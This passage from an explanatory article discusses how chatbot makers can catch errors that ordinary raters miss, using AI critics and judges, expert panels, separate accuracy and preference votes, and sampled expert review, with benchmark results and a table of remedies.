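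Automatic checks are even cheaper, but they can be crude. A program could flag any answer that mentions methotrexate and "daily", at almost no cost per answer. It would miss "take one tablet each morning" and wrongly flag "never take this daily".

### AI critics and judges

A company can help ordinary raters notice more instead of replacing them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to critique computer code, partly by having people insert bugs for it to find. When the code contained errors that a language model had made naturally, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Its critiques also included problems that didn't exist. People who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

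A critic could be especially helpful when raters are able to check a fact but have no reason to doubt it. Suppose that raters notice 20% of errors alone. If a critic points out half of all errors and raters confirm 80% of those, while still noticing 20% of the rest, their detection rate rises to

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

The gain from a critic model depends on it finding the chatbot's errors. If both models learned the same false claim, the critic won't flag it, and the rater may trust the answer more because it passed a check.

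More recently, none of the AI judges tested for *JuICE* found more than 48% of the cultural errors that native speakers had identified. More than half of the passages flagged by the judge with the best overall score weren't among the confirmed errors, though some may have been real errors that one reviewer had rejected. The judges were better at finding subtle errors when the researchers gave them definitions and examples of each type. So experts can improve an AI judge by describing the kinds of mistakes to look for, as well as by judging answers themselves.

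An AI judge's verdicts can also depend heavily on its instructions. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, using experts' judgements as the standard. With ordinary instructions, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, labelled nearly every proposal sound, so it identified all the sound ones but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With more aggressive instructions, it identified 55.6% of the unsound proposals but also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Newer models may do better, but a company that relies on any AI judge needs expert labels to measure how often it accepts bad work and how often it rejects good work.

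AI judges agree only moderately with experts on open-ended questions. Zhao and colleagues tested AI judges on *SciArena*'s votes, and the best, OpenAI's o3, chose the same answer as the researcher 65.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *TASTE* found a similar weakness in models much newer than o3, which dates from 2025. The best of them, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

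With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Models have evidently not improved steadily at this task as AI has advanced in general. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap, partly because Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different research questions.

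The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the models, since the researchers had discussed the proposals and revised their scores. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* asked about web search and doubted that either side had enough resources to give a considered opinion. More fundamentally, the labels record which proposals the researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed, so a model with better judgement than the researchers could get a low score. The test still shows that these models can't yet stand in for this group of experts.

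An AI judge built on a current model should reliably catch a daily dose of methotrexate if it has access to a reference book, since they all give the correct schedule. A company can save its experts' time by using AI to catch errors like that and asking experts about answers that depend on unwritten knowledge or whose results nobody can yet check.

### Whose preferences should count

Giving experts more influence means giving other users less. A chatbot that mostly serves patients could end up writing for pharmacists, and patients might reasonably object that they are the ones who have to understand its answers.

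The objection is good when experts get extra weight on every comparison. Consider two correct answers about methotrexate, one in plain language and one full of technical terms. Patients prefer the plain one 80% of the time and pharmacists 30% of the time. If pharmacists cast 20% of the votes, the plain answer wins with 70%. If the company weights pharmacists' votes to make up 70% of the total, the plain answer loses with 45%. That much weight might be needed to reject an answer that recommends a dangerous dose, but here it overrules patients on a matter of taste.

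A company can ask about accuracy and preference separately. Experts first check each answer for factual errors, and the company discards any answer that contains one, however popular it is. Everyone then votes on the rest. For a medical answer, for example, experts would check the dose, and patients would judge whether the explanation is clear and kind. This is also more informative for training than a single vote, because the company can see whether an answer was rejected for its facts or its style.

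Some judgements depend on both expert knowledge and patients' preferences, such as how strongly a chatbot should warn about a drug's risk of liver damage. Pharmacists know how often the damage happens, but patients have to live with the worry, and a frightening warning might lead some to stop taking a drug they need. The company could tell patients the relevant facts before asking which warning they prefer, so that their votes reflect what they want rather than gaps in their knowledge.

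Deciding who counts as an expert can also exclude people. *JuICE* recruited people who had spent at least half their lives in the relevant country and treated them as authorities on how a story would sound there. By the same reasoning, people with rheumatoid arthritis are experts on whether someone with stiff fingers can manage the packaging, which a panel of professors might not think to ask about.

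Experts also have their own interests and fashions. A pharmacist might mark down an answer because it tells patients they don't need to consult a pharmacist. The company should therefore require a reason that someone else can check before it removes a popular answer. If qualified people still disagree after discussing the answer, the company should keep it, and the chatbot may do best to explain the disagreement. Under these rules experts can't veto every answer they know is wrong, so some real errors will survive, but the veto will be much harder to abuse.

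### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid follow-up of a random sample | Silence that depends on what experts thought | Payment and repeated contact for each person | When many still don't answer, or the company can't identify experts |
| Exit interviews | Ignorance of why experts left | Staff time for each interview | When people misremember, or the company needs precise rates |
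| Randomly timed requests | Users choosing when to give feedback | Little money, some annoyance | When experts ignore the request or no longer ask about their field |
| Easier corrections, with replies | The effort and thanklessness of speaking up | Design work and staff to check and reply | When experts have already left, or false reports swamp real ones |
| Paid experts, with questions sent by subject | Errors that ordinary raters can't see | Several dollars or more per answer | When the important answers never reach the panel |
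| Voting sites for specialists | Shortage of votes on hard questions | Running a service that experts find useful | When voters don't know the answers to their own questions |
| Opt-in test groups | Problems that nobody has reported yet | Little | When the company treats volunteers as typical |
| Rubrics and automatic checks | Known errors, across every answer | Expert time at the start and for updates | When an error is one that nobody foresaw |
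| AI critics and judges | Errors that a model can spot or look up | Computing, plus expert labels to test them | When the judge shares the chatbot's mistake or lacks the judgement |

A random follow-up is a sensible first step because it can show whether the company has a problem. If silent experts agree with the vocal ones, as the nurses did about their hospitals, the company can spend its money elsewhere. If the silent experts are far more critical, interviews and expert reviews can show what they object to, and the company can turn the recurring errors into rubrics and automatic checks.

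The cheaper remedies still need some expert review afterwards. If an expert charges $100 an hour and reviews 12 answers an hour, $10,000 pays for 1,200 reviews. The company might spend most of them on high-risk subjects but keep 300 for a random sample of answers that its AI judge has passed. If pharmacists find no errors in those 300, and would have noticed any, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed answers contain one. If they find a dozen, the judge is missing errors in about 4% of the answers it passes. Thumbs-up ratings from patients would not have revealed this, however many the company collected.
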